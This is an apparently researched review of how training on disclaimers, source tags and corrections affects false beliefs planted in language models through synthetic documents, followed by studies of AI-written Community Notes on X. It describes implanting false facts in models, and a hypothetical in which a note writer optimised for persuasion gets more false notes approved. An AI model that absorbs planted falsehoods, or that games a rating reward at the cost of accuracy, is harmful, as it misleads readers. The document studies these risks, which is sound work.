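The 24 false facts ranged from plausible recent events to "egregious" falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Slocum's team didn't count a fact as believed just because the model repeated it. They ran three kinds of tests:

- **Use in related tasks.** They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked which baking temperature the answer implied.
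- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that its recent training contained something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the fact for four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate true statements from false ones. They then checked where it placed the implanted fact.

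Most implanted facts scored well on all three measures, though the blatantly false ones often failed. A stricter probe distinguished most implanted facts from real knowledge, but not the most plausible ones. Larger models absorbed false facts at least as readily as smaller ones, so scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

Slocum's team next put a disclaimer at the top of every document, saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both reduced belief in the egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Calling each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" didn't help either.

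When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimers and recognised that the documents were false. Misreading negation therefore can't be the main reason the disclaimers failed, although models do make that mistake in prompts. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that in 37–71% of cases, recent models repeated their original answer when the question was negated, for instance by answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

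A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did no better. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) fine-tuned it on documents about invented people and events, with or without strongly worded warnings above and below each text. The table shows the share of answers after training that treated the documents' claims as false.

| Planted claim | No warnings | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| The singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics | 22% | 22% |
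| A fictional dentist practises in Portland | 30% | 0% |
| Facts about 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| Facts about 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% |

The Sheeran result is a little surprising, because the claim is outlandish and Slocum's disclaimers worked on outlandish claims. Penman's model is much smaller, which may explain the difference. Plausible claims matter more for fact-checking, since few fact-checkers work on claims as outlandish as inverse-cube gravity.

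Below the warning, these documents support the false claim from beginning to end, whereas a fact-check argues against it and describes what happened instead. A closer real-world counterpart is a false news story that a web crawler copied along with a platform's warning label. A post with a community note falls between the two, because the note gives a reason and can be as long as the post.

### Tags for reliable and unreliable sources

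An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. If a model could learn that one source is usually right and another usually wrong, it might later absorb less from the second. A developer could then mark false claims as coming from an unreliable source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this idea in two stages in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), mainly with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters.

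In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and question-answer pairs. Each definition began with a tag, a random string standing for a source, and linked a made-up name to a famous person. The answers fit the definitions that had the reliable tag. If one of these linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, for example, an answer might call xyz a queen. The answers did not fit the definitions that had the unreliable tag, so a definition might link "abc" to Socrates while an answer said that abc had lived in the United Kingdom.

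In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new names with the same two tags, but no questions. The researchers then asked it about the new names, and it answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. Since the tags were random strings and the second stage didn't reward treating them differently, the model must have learned the difference in the first stage.

The effect held across 20 repetitions with fresh names and tags, but it was small, and Krasheninnikov's team describes the data as toy datasets. When asked directly whom a name stood for, the model also did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, which doesn't fit the hopeful reading. The researchers couldn't explain this, although the reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages into one.

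Another experiment used "is" and "is not" as the two tags, without the first stage. The model's answers reflected "is" statements more than "is not" statements when it was asked directly for the person's name, but not when it was asked about details such as the country where the person had lived. Plain negation therefore only partly protected the model from learning false statements, much as the disclaimers did.

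A model can also learn to treat a tag as reliable because the text it marks agrees with the rest of the training data, even if that data is false. If hundreds of websites repeat a conspiracy theory, a source that promotes it will look consistent. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that this kind of agreement could poison a model. If a tag is usually right, the model may also rely on it in the cases where it is wrong. When the tags were accurate for 95% of names, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers.

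Slocum's team found no such effect with ordinary signs of credibility. The model absorbed the false facts equally well whether they rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. With 40,000 documents supporting the same claim, a small preference for reliable sources could easily go unnoticed. Other researchers have added information such as a page's web domain to training text, but *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in models, describes the resulting models as small proofs of concept.

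### Repairing a false answer with true statements

If a model has learned a false claim, a developer could leave the claim out of later training and hope the model forgets it, or train the model on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu compared these approaches. They first trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", up to 1,000 for each country, and then continued training.

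Extra training that left out the false statements didn't stop the model from giving false answers. In one study, it gave the false capital for 121 of 165 prompts before this training and 146 afterwards. Training on the matching true statements did suppress the false answers. In another set of runs, models trained this way preferred the true capital in 96–100% of direct comparisons.

Tian and Rizoiu then checked whether the repaired models could use the fact. They built a game with eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. A fixed program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The program can tolerate one wrong answer.

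The repaired models led the program to the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random picks. Models that had received the same extra training on the truth, but had never trained on the false capitals, reached 88.4%. The repaired models' answers had become nearly random. They said "true" to about half the questions, whichever answer was right. The program picked the false capital on just 25 of 825 boards, so belief in the old falsehood doesn't explain its wrong choices.

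That result comes from three runs in which false statements had replaced the true ones. When the researchers added false statements beside true ones, repaired models still chose correctly 82.7% of the time and did not do consistently worse than models that had never seen the falsehoods. This second setup is closer to the web, where a rumour and its correction usually both appear. With Llama and Gemma, the corrective training harmed decisions even in models that had seen no false statements, so some of the damage can come from the extra training itself. Developers should still test repaired models on tasks that use the corrected fact, as well as on direct questions about it.

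The bushfire posts show why a correction's wording matters. Tian and Rizoiu trained separate copies of a Qwen model on the false posts, corrected versions of them, and neutral text. When asked for summaries and briefings about the fires, the copies trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so searching for the number would have missed the other 8.

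In a follow-up experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately:

| Training text | Answers that mention arson arrests |
|---|---|
| 24 people, "arrests for arson" | 58.3% |
| 183 people, "arrests for arson" | 66.7% |
| 24 people, charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% |
| 183 people, charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% |

A fact-check that changed only the number, to "24 arrests for arson", could therefore still teach the false story. The corrected posts also didn't teach the true figure. At the end of training, no copy of the model answered 24 when the researchers asked how many people police had charged over deliberate fires. But the corrected posts led to fewer wrong conclusions about whether the number exceeded 50 or 100, with 48 errors in 96 tests, compared with 86 for the false posts and 68 for neutral text.

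### Better judgement or more disbelief

The third outcome, general scepticism, needs its own measurement. Kanaan and colleagues use two numbers to separate it from better judgement. The first is AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen true claim as more credible than a randomly chosen false one. The second is the criterion, *c*, which measures how strongly the model leans towards disbelief:

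*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of true claims believed) + *z*(share of false claims believed)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher *c* means more disbelief. In this invented example, a model starts by believing 84% of true claims and half of false ones. Training then changes it in one of two ways. The AUC figures assume that credibility ratings for true and false claims form bell curves of equal width.

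| | True claims believed | False claims believed | AUC | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84% | 50% | 0.76 | −0.5 |
| After, with more disbelief | 50% | 16% | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| After, with better judgement | 84% | 16% | 0.92 | 0 |

After either change, the model accepts 16% of false claims as true, so a test of only false claims, like the immunization team's, would give it the same score. The criterion rises in both cases because the model accepts fewer claims overall. AUC rises only if the model gets better at telling true claims from false ones.

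Kanaan's team used these measures to test the effect of putting warnings and examples of misinformation in a prompt, without any training. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the warnings and examples raised *c* by 0.34 to 0.38 but AUC by less than 0.035, so most of the change was general disbelief. With Google's Gemma-2-27B, examples from fact-checking archives raised AUC by 0.072, while machine-written examples lowered it by the same amount. Even an unrelated message lowered Gemma's ratings, and it lowered them more for genuine text than for generated text.

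These AUC figures measure how well a model distinguishes generated text from genuine text, not false text from true text. Annotators checked 150 of the generated items and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The method would suit a test of training on fact-checks, but that test would need claims known to be true or false.

The team's fine-tuning experiment did use notices known to be false. When the models first rated each notice's credibility, the rate of harmful actions in response to real attacks was 97% for the Llama control model and 27% after training on both kinds of notice. For Gemma, the rates were 99% and 16%. Correct actions on genuine requests fell from 99.5% to 97% for Llama, but from 99% to 84% for Gemma. Llama therefore became much more selective with little loss of correct actions, while Gemma also became more reluctant in general.

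### Warnings, verdict fields and answered questions

A developer can present the same correction in several forms, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Format | What the model learns to predict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A warning above a false article | The warning and the whole article | Slocum and colleagues and Penman found little effect on plausible claims |
| A verdict field next to the claim | "False", and sometimes the claim too | Indirect, from tags and "is not" statements, with small or partial effects |
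| A question answered with the correction | The correction | Penman found a strong effect on the claims covered |
| A true statement alone | The truth | Tian and Rizoiu found that it suppressed false answers, but didn't always restore decisions |

Penman tested both the warnings and the question format. For the question format, the model was trained on the false documents without warnings, and to imitate answers from a copy of itself that had been told the content was fictional. It then treated the Sheeran and dentist claims as false in at least 90% of its answers to other questions. Unlike a warning above an article, this format shows the model what to say when a user asks.

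Penman tried this format on only two claims, because covering the 74 other invented subjects would have taken about a thousand new questions. Penman's main proposal is a separate module that adjusts the training updates so that the model learns the documents' content as fiction. The module did nearly as well on most of the claims, but has so far worked only on one small model. The questions are easier to write for fact-checks, because a professional has already written the correction.

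With a question-and-answer format, a developer can also avoid training the model to predict the false claim. In supervised fine-tuning on conversations, developers usually train the model only on the replies, so a false claim in the user's question is just context. Slocum's team found that models learned false facts better when trained on both sides of a conversation than on the replies alone. A developer who wants to teach corrections should therefore train only on the replies.

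Presenting false facts in conversations doesn't by itself keep a model from absorbing them. When Slocum's team wrote replies that asserted a false fact and put a disclaimer in the conversation, the model still absorbed the plausible facts. It didn't absorb them when each conversation began with an instruction that the facts were false and that the model should pretend they were true. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the model learned to play a role, which it dropped once the instruction was gone. The same instruction was less effective when placed above ordinary documents.

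A warning's wording may also matter. In an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong by the user gabeorosan, a plain statement that a document was false had little effect on the model's belief in it. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's denial of about the same length, significantly reduced belief. If this holds up, a fact-check that quotes a fire chief's denial could reduce a model's belief in a claim more than the label "False" would.

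None of these experiments used the verdict fields that fact-checkers publish, so the effect of those fields can only be inferred. A claim followed by the word "False" in a pretraining corpus resembles a very short warning, and probably works no better than a longer one. Training the model to answer "False" when asked about the claim at least teaches it to reject the claim, though not to say what happened instead.

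Full fact-check articles are probably better at teaching a model that a claim is false than false articles with warnings, because much of their text is about the evidence against the claim. This is also an inference, and the amount of text could matter more than its format. In Slocum's experiments, models typically learned false facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Few rumours get thousands of fact-checks, but a viral one may have thousands of uncorrected copies.

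It is also uncertain whether these results hold for pretraining at scale. Apart from a toy version of the tag experiment, these experiments all further trained an existing model, usually on many documents about a few claims. In pretraining, a rumour and its fact-check are usually separate pages among billions, and *The SMeL Test* points out that models often don't see several documents together during training. A developer could measure the effect of fact-checks by pretraining small models on the same web text, with the fact-checks left as published, rewritten as answered questions, or removed, and then asking each model about the false claims and similar true ones.

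## Whether raters reward accuracy, tested on AI-written notes

A developer who wants to use community ratings as a reward needs to know whether raters reward accuracy. The closest thing to a real test is X's programme for AI note writers, in which a model writes a note, people rate it, and the developer adjusts the system in response. Li and colleagues propose automating this loop with RLCF, which trains the model on predicted ratings, but a developer can also change prompts and filters by hand. *World's First AI Community Note* (Young, 2025) describes how Nathan Young built one of the first of these writers. According to R Street Institute, the first version produced too many poor notes and did better after Young added a stronger filter for satire and rhetorical questions.

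### Access and feedback

X requires operators to have developer access and to enrol their account as an AI note writer. According to Miller and colleagues, the account must then pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent trial notes before raters see any of its work. At least 95% of the notes need working links, and at least 98% must get past a filter for harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small model trained on past ratings to predict whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without giving an opinion. At least 30% of the trial notes must score higher than the lowest-scoring fifth of displayed notes. None of the checks tests whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that had started this process by June 2026, 32 went on to publish a note.

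A new AI writer may submit 10 notes a day, and its limit later changes depending on how its notes are rated. X tells the operator each note's status. If a writer's displayed notes outnumber its rejected ones by at least 100 over 90 days, X also sends the operator ratings as they arrive, with the reasons raters selected, such as "missing key points".

X's own Community Writer uses this feedback even when it isn't training a model. One of its filters compares each draft with 100 of the writer's recent displayed notes and 100 that raters rejected or the writer deleted, and discards drafts that repeat a past mistake. Another filter is more relevant to accuracy, because it compares pictures in the post with screenshots of the pages the note cites. In June 2026 the system drafted notes in about 240,000 cases, submitted them in about 40,000 and had a note displayed in about 3,600. With so much selection,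 raters' preferences can shape the published notes even if the model's parameters never change.

### One AI writer compared with human notes

The most careful comparison is in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), by Li and Bakker, who also worked on the RLCF proposal. They evaluated their own AI writer, which used Grok-4-fast to search the web and X, and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. They prompted Grok-4-fast to look for sources from across the political spectrum, to make the notes acceptable to more people. Both models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better research.

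From November 2025 to January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on posts from the same set, and 814 of the posts received notes from both the system and people. Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. They grouped the raters by viewpoint, as measured on the bridging algorithm's scale.

| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
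|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups favoured the AI notes, but the advantage was about half as large among right-leaning raters. Their advantage shrinks further in a statistical model that accounts for differences between individual raters and notes. On a scale where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher.

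Li and Bakker also fitted a curve that uses each rater's exact viewpoint. On this curve, AI notes have an advantage of about 0.05 at −0.8, well to the left, and a disadvantage of about 0.09 at +0.8. The AI notes therefore had wide support, but the raters furthest to the right seem to have preferred notes written by people.

Despite the better ratings, X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones.

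### Why better-rated notes appeared less often

Timing explains much of this. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, but an AI writer has to wait until enough users have flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes stay visible longer and collect more ratings. The median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

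Having few ratings reduces a note's helpfulness score even if all of them are positive. Li and Bakker explain that the bridging algorithm pulls every note's score towards zero with the same strength, while the ratings pull it the other way more strongly as their number grows. A note with 22 ratings therefore scores lower than an equally popular note with 51.

Li and Bakker tried several ways of making the comparison fairer:

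| Notes and ratings compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes with at least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| AI and human notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Only ratings by people who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The last row comes from what Li and Bakker call the common-rater analysis. If a post had two notes and someone rated only one, they dropped that person's rating, so the same people judged all the notes on each post. They then reran the scoring algorithm on the remaining 13,721 ratings to work out which notes would have been displayed. The percentages are low because each note kept only a few ratings.

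In this analysis, which removed the timing problem, AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for human notes. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small relative to the 0.40 threshold for displaying a note. Raters who judged an AI note and a human note on the same post gave both the same rating in 71% of comparisons, preferred the AI note in 15.8%, and preferred the human note in 13.2%.

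### Seven months of AI notes

The R Street Institute's results were much more favourable to AI. It compared the 31,464 notes that 24 AI writers submitted in the seven months up to March 2026 with all the notes people wrote in the same period.

| Status | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Unresolved | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| No status yet | 8.2% | 7.4% |
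| Verdict success rate | 88.8% | 68.5% |

The institute introduced the "verdict success rate" to separate a note's quality from the shortage of raters. It is the number of notes displayed divided by the number either displayed or rejected. This leaves out about 80% of AI notes and 87% of human ones.

The verdict success rate leaves out notes with too few ratings, which is reasonable, but it also leaves out notes that failed because their support came from one political side. A writer with 9 displayed notes, 1 rejected note and 90 that divided raters would have a rate of 90%. An operator can also raise the rate by deleting notes as soon as bad ratings arrive, because a deleted note may never receive a "not helpful" status.

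R Street Institute also estimates that 6,193 more AI notes would be displayed if the 7,040 with too few ratings received enough. This assumes that raters would like the neglected notes as much as the ones they chose to rate, which is probably too optimistic. Miller and colleagues point out that contributors can skip notes they don't find helpful, so a lack of ratings can itself be a sign that raters found a note unhelpful.

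The two studies report different display rates mainly because they compare AI notes with different human notes. Li and Bakker used human notes on posts that users had already flagged as misleading. R Street Institute used all human notes, including many on cryptocurrency spam and on posts that attracted little attention. It also included notes saying that a post was *not* misleading, which AI writers cannot submit. The share of human notes displayed was 18.0% in the first comparison and 8.9% in the second, so the choice of posts may account for most of the AI writers' apparent advantage. R Street Institute found the same pattern within each broad topic, but posts on the same topic can still vary widely in how many people see them.

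The AI writers also differed. Li and Bakker tested a single system, while the 24 accounts had verdict success rates ranging from 31.6% for one to above 86% for several.

### What a helpful rating doesn't measure

Both studies measured what raters thought of the notes, and neither checked whether the notes were correct. R Street Institute treats the verdict success rate as a signal of quality. Miller and colleagues say that earlier work found Community Notes accurate, citing the audit of Covid vaccine notes from 2022 and 2023, before X admitted any AI writers.

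The reasons raters gave are more informative than the ratings. In Li and Bakker's data, raters praised the sources in 58.2% of favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 51.2% for human notes. They called the note argumentative or biased in 15.4% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 22.3% for human notes. They called it incorrect in 24.0% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters therefore preferred the AI notes' sourcing and tone but showed no clear preference for their accuracy. AI notes did receive fewer unfavourable ratings, so the share of all raters who called them incorrect was probably somewhat lower than for human notes. But these judgments are raters' opinions, and a rater who doesn't know the subject may miss an error or see one that isn't there.

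De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied X's Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises when contributors suggest changes. They looked at 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion. The helpfulness score rose by an extra 0.085 on average if a suggestion had challenged the draft's main claim, and by an extra 0.081 if one had been about formatting. Whether a suggestion criticized a source or could be verified had no clear effect.

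If these figures are right, training a model to maximize the helpfulness score would reward it almost as much for tidying a note as for correcting its central claim. The sample is small, though, and the revisions may have differed in other ways. X also uses a language model to screen the drafts for accuracy before people rate them, so raters may see fewer serious errors.

There is some indirect evidence that raters respond to accuracy. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer's advantage was large on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find. It was small or absent on posts about AI-generated content, where the writer had no tools for detecting fake images. If raters cared only about polite wording, the advantage should have been similar on every subject. But raters may have been responding to the better sources rather than checking the claims.

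Claims that media is fake or altered would be a good place to look for errors in AI-written notes. AI writers labelled the post as containing manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for people, according to R Street Institute. The institute attributes the difference to AI's natural advantage in detecting altered images, but Li and Bakker's result suggests that at least one AI writer had no advantage in detecting them.

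### False notes and how an audit could count them

AI writers do make serious mistakes. In October 2025 one of the most productive, an account called Zesty Walnut Grackle, proposed a note saying that a news clip of that month's "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that NewsGuard and the BBC both established that the footage was new. Screenshots of the note spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted. The AI writer eventually proposed a correction.

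CJR describes other errors, including a note that called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second term and another that dated a September 2025 incident to "after Trump's presidency ended". X's raters didn't approve any of these notes for display, which is evidence that they catch at least some falsehoods. The errors they missed are harder to find because they look like ordinary displayed notes, so a list of known mistakes isn't enough to calculate an error rate.

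A rising display rate also doesn't show that a writer is becoming more accurate. Suppose an AI writer submits 1,000 notes, of which 100 are false, and raters approve 20% of the accurate notes and 2% of the false ones. X then displays 180 accurate notes and 2 false ones. The developer adjusts the system to write more persuasively, and approval rises to 30% for accurate notes and 10% for false ones. X now displays 270 accurate notes and 10 false ones. The display rate rises from 18.2% to 28%, but the false share of displayed notes more than triples, from 1.1% to 3.6%. None of the published comparisons of ratings could distinguish this hypothetical change from a real improvement in accuracy.

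A researcher could measure the accuracy of displayed notes by giving fact-checkers a random sample without saying who wrote them or how raters had scored them. To test the ratings as a training reward, the researcher should also check how often the higher-scoring of two notes on the same post is more accurate. The 814 posts with both AI and human notes in Li and Bakker's study would suit this comparison, and the notes are public.

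### Where AI writers get their facts

Many AI notes depend on professional journalists and fact-checkers. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and Snopes in 3.9%, compared with 1.6% and 0.7% of human notes on the same posts. People more often linked to other posts on X, which appeared in 18.7% of their notes. R Street Institute also lists AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact among the AI writers' leading sources.

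DiResta's election bot may need such intermediaries even when an official has answered a rumour on Facebook or X, because it may not be able to retrieve the reply. In other cases there is nothing to cite until somebody who knows the circumstances investigates, which an AI writer generally can't do.

Citing a fact-check can make a note more reliable. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that fact-checking articles go through several rounds of editorial scrutiny, while notes get little oversight. But a note that relies on a fact-check doesn't independently confirm it. If Snopes makes an error and ten AI notes repeat it, a developer who treats the article and the notes as separate sources will count the same error eleven times.

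A model trained on notes that cite PolitiFact may score well on a test of PolitiFact's verdicts because its training data included the answers. To prevent this, developers should sort notes by the source they cite and exclude from training those that rely on the fact-checks used in the test.

Fact-checkers don't expect AI writers to replace them. In interviews for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, 29 of them described AI writers and community notes as tools that can support professional work. If platforms' cuts leave fewer fact-checkers, AI writers will have fewer fact-checks to cite.

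### Who writes the archive

AI notes made up 13.9% of displayed notes in the archive R Street Institute studied. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of displayed notes, according to Indicator, which attributed the work to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. Most of it turned out to come from X's own six accounts. In September, these accounts produced more than 90% of AI notes and 55% of all displayed notes, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*, a newsletter item written with Alexios Mantzarlis.

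DiResta and Mantzarlis doubt that better notes explain these accounts' success. Counting deleted notes, about 9% of the accounts' notes are displayed, which is similar to the rate for other leading AI writers and below that of some of the most prolific human writers. X's advantages are scale and access. Its engineers can use Grok and search X for free, while outsiders have to pay for both.

Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, replied to Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on display shows how much people value them. People have to approve every displayed note, so the number is evidence that raters find many of them useful. But it also grows when X submits more notes, even if raters like each one no better than before. A better argument for Coleman's view is that, by Miller and colleagues' count, 29% of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes go to notes that end up on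 display, compared with 17% for the most successful human writers. That shows that the system makes good use of raters' time, but it doesn't measure whether the notes are accurate.

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. They report that the number of notes displayed per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. If X's accounts wrote 55% of the new total, everyone else was producing about a sixth fewer displayed notes than before. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from slightly different periods. R Street Institute saw no fall in the number of notes people wrote up to March 2026, so human notes may now be getting less attention from raters.

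Recent displayed notes are less varied as training data than notes written by thousands of people with different knowledge and habits, because X's own system now writes more than half of them. That system chooses posts partly by predicting where a note will succeed. If it often misreads a certain kind of source and raters don't notice, the training data for the next model will contain the same error many times, each time labeled as approved by both political sides. The ratings still come from people, so they remain useful for training a reward model. But that model would mostly learn how people judge the style of notes that X's system writes, and might judge other kinds of writing badly.

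The developer can filter these notes out, since the Community Writer's published code lists the accounts it has used. But 42% of the posts with a displayed note in June 2026 had notes only from AI writers, so filtering would leave those posts without any correction. Keeping only human notes also wouldn't remove AI's influence, since 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample cited an answer from Grok.
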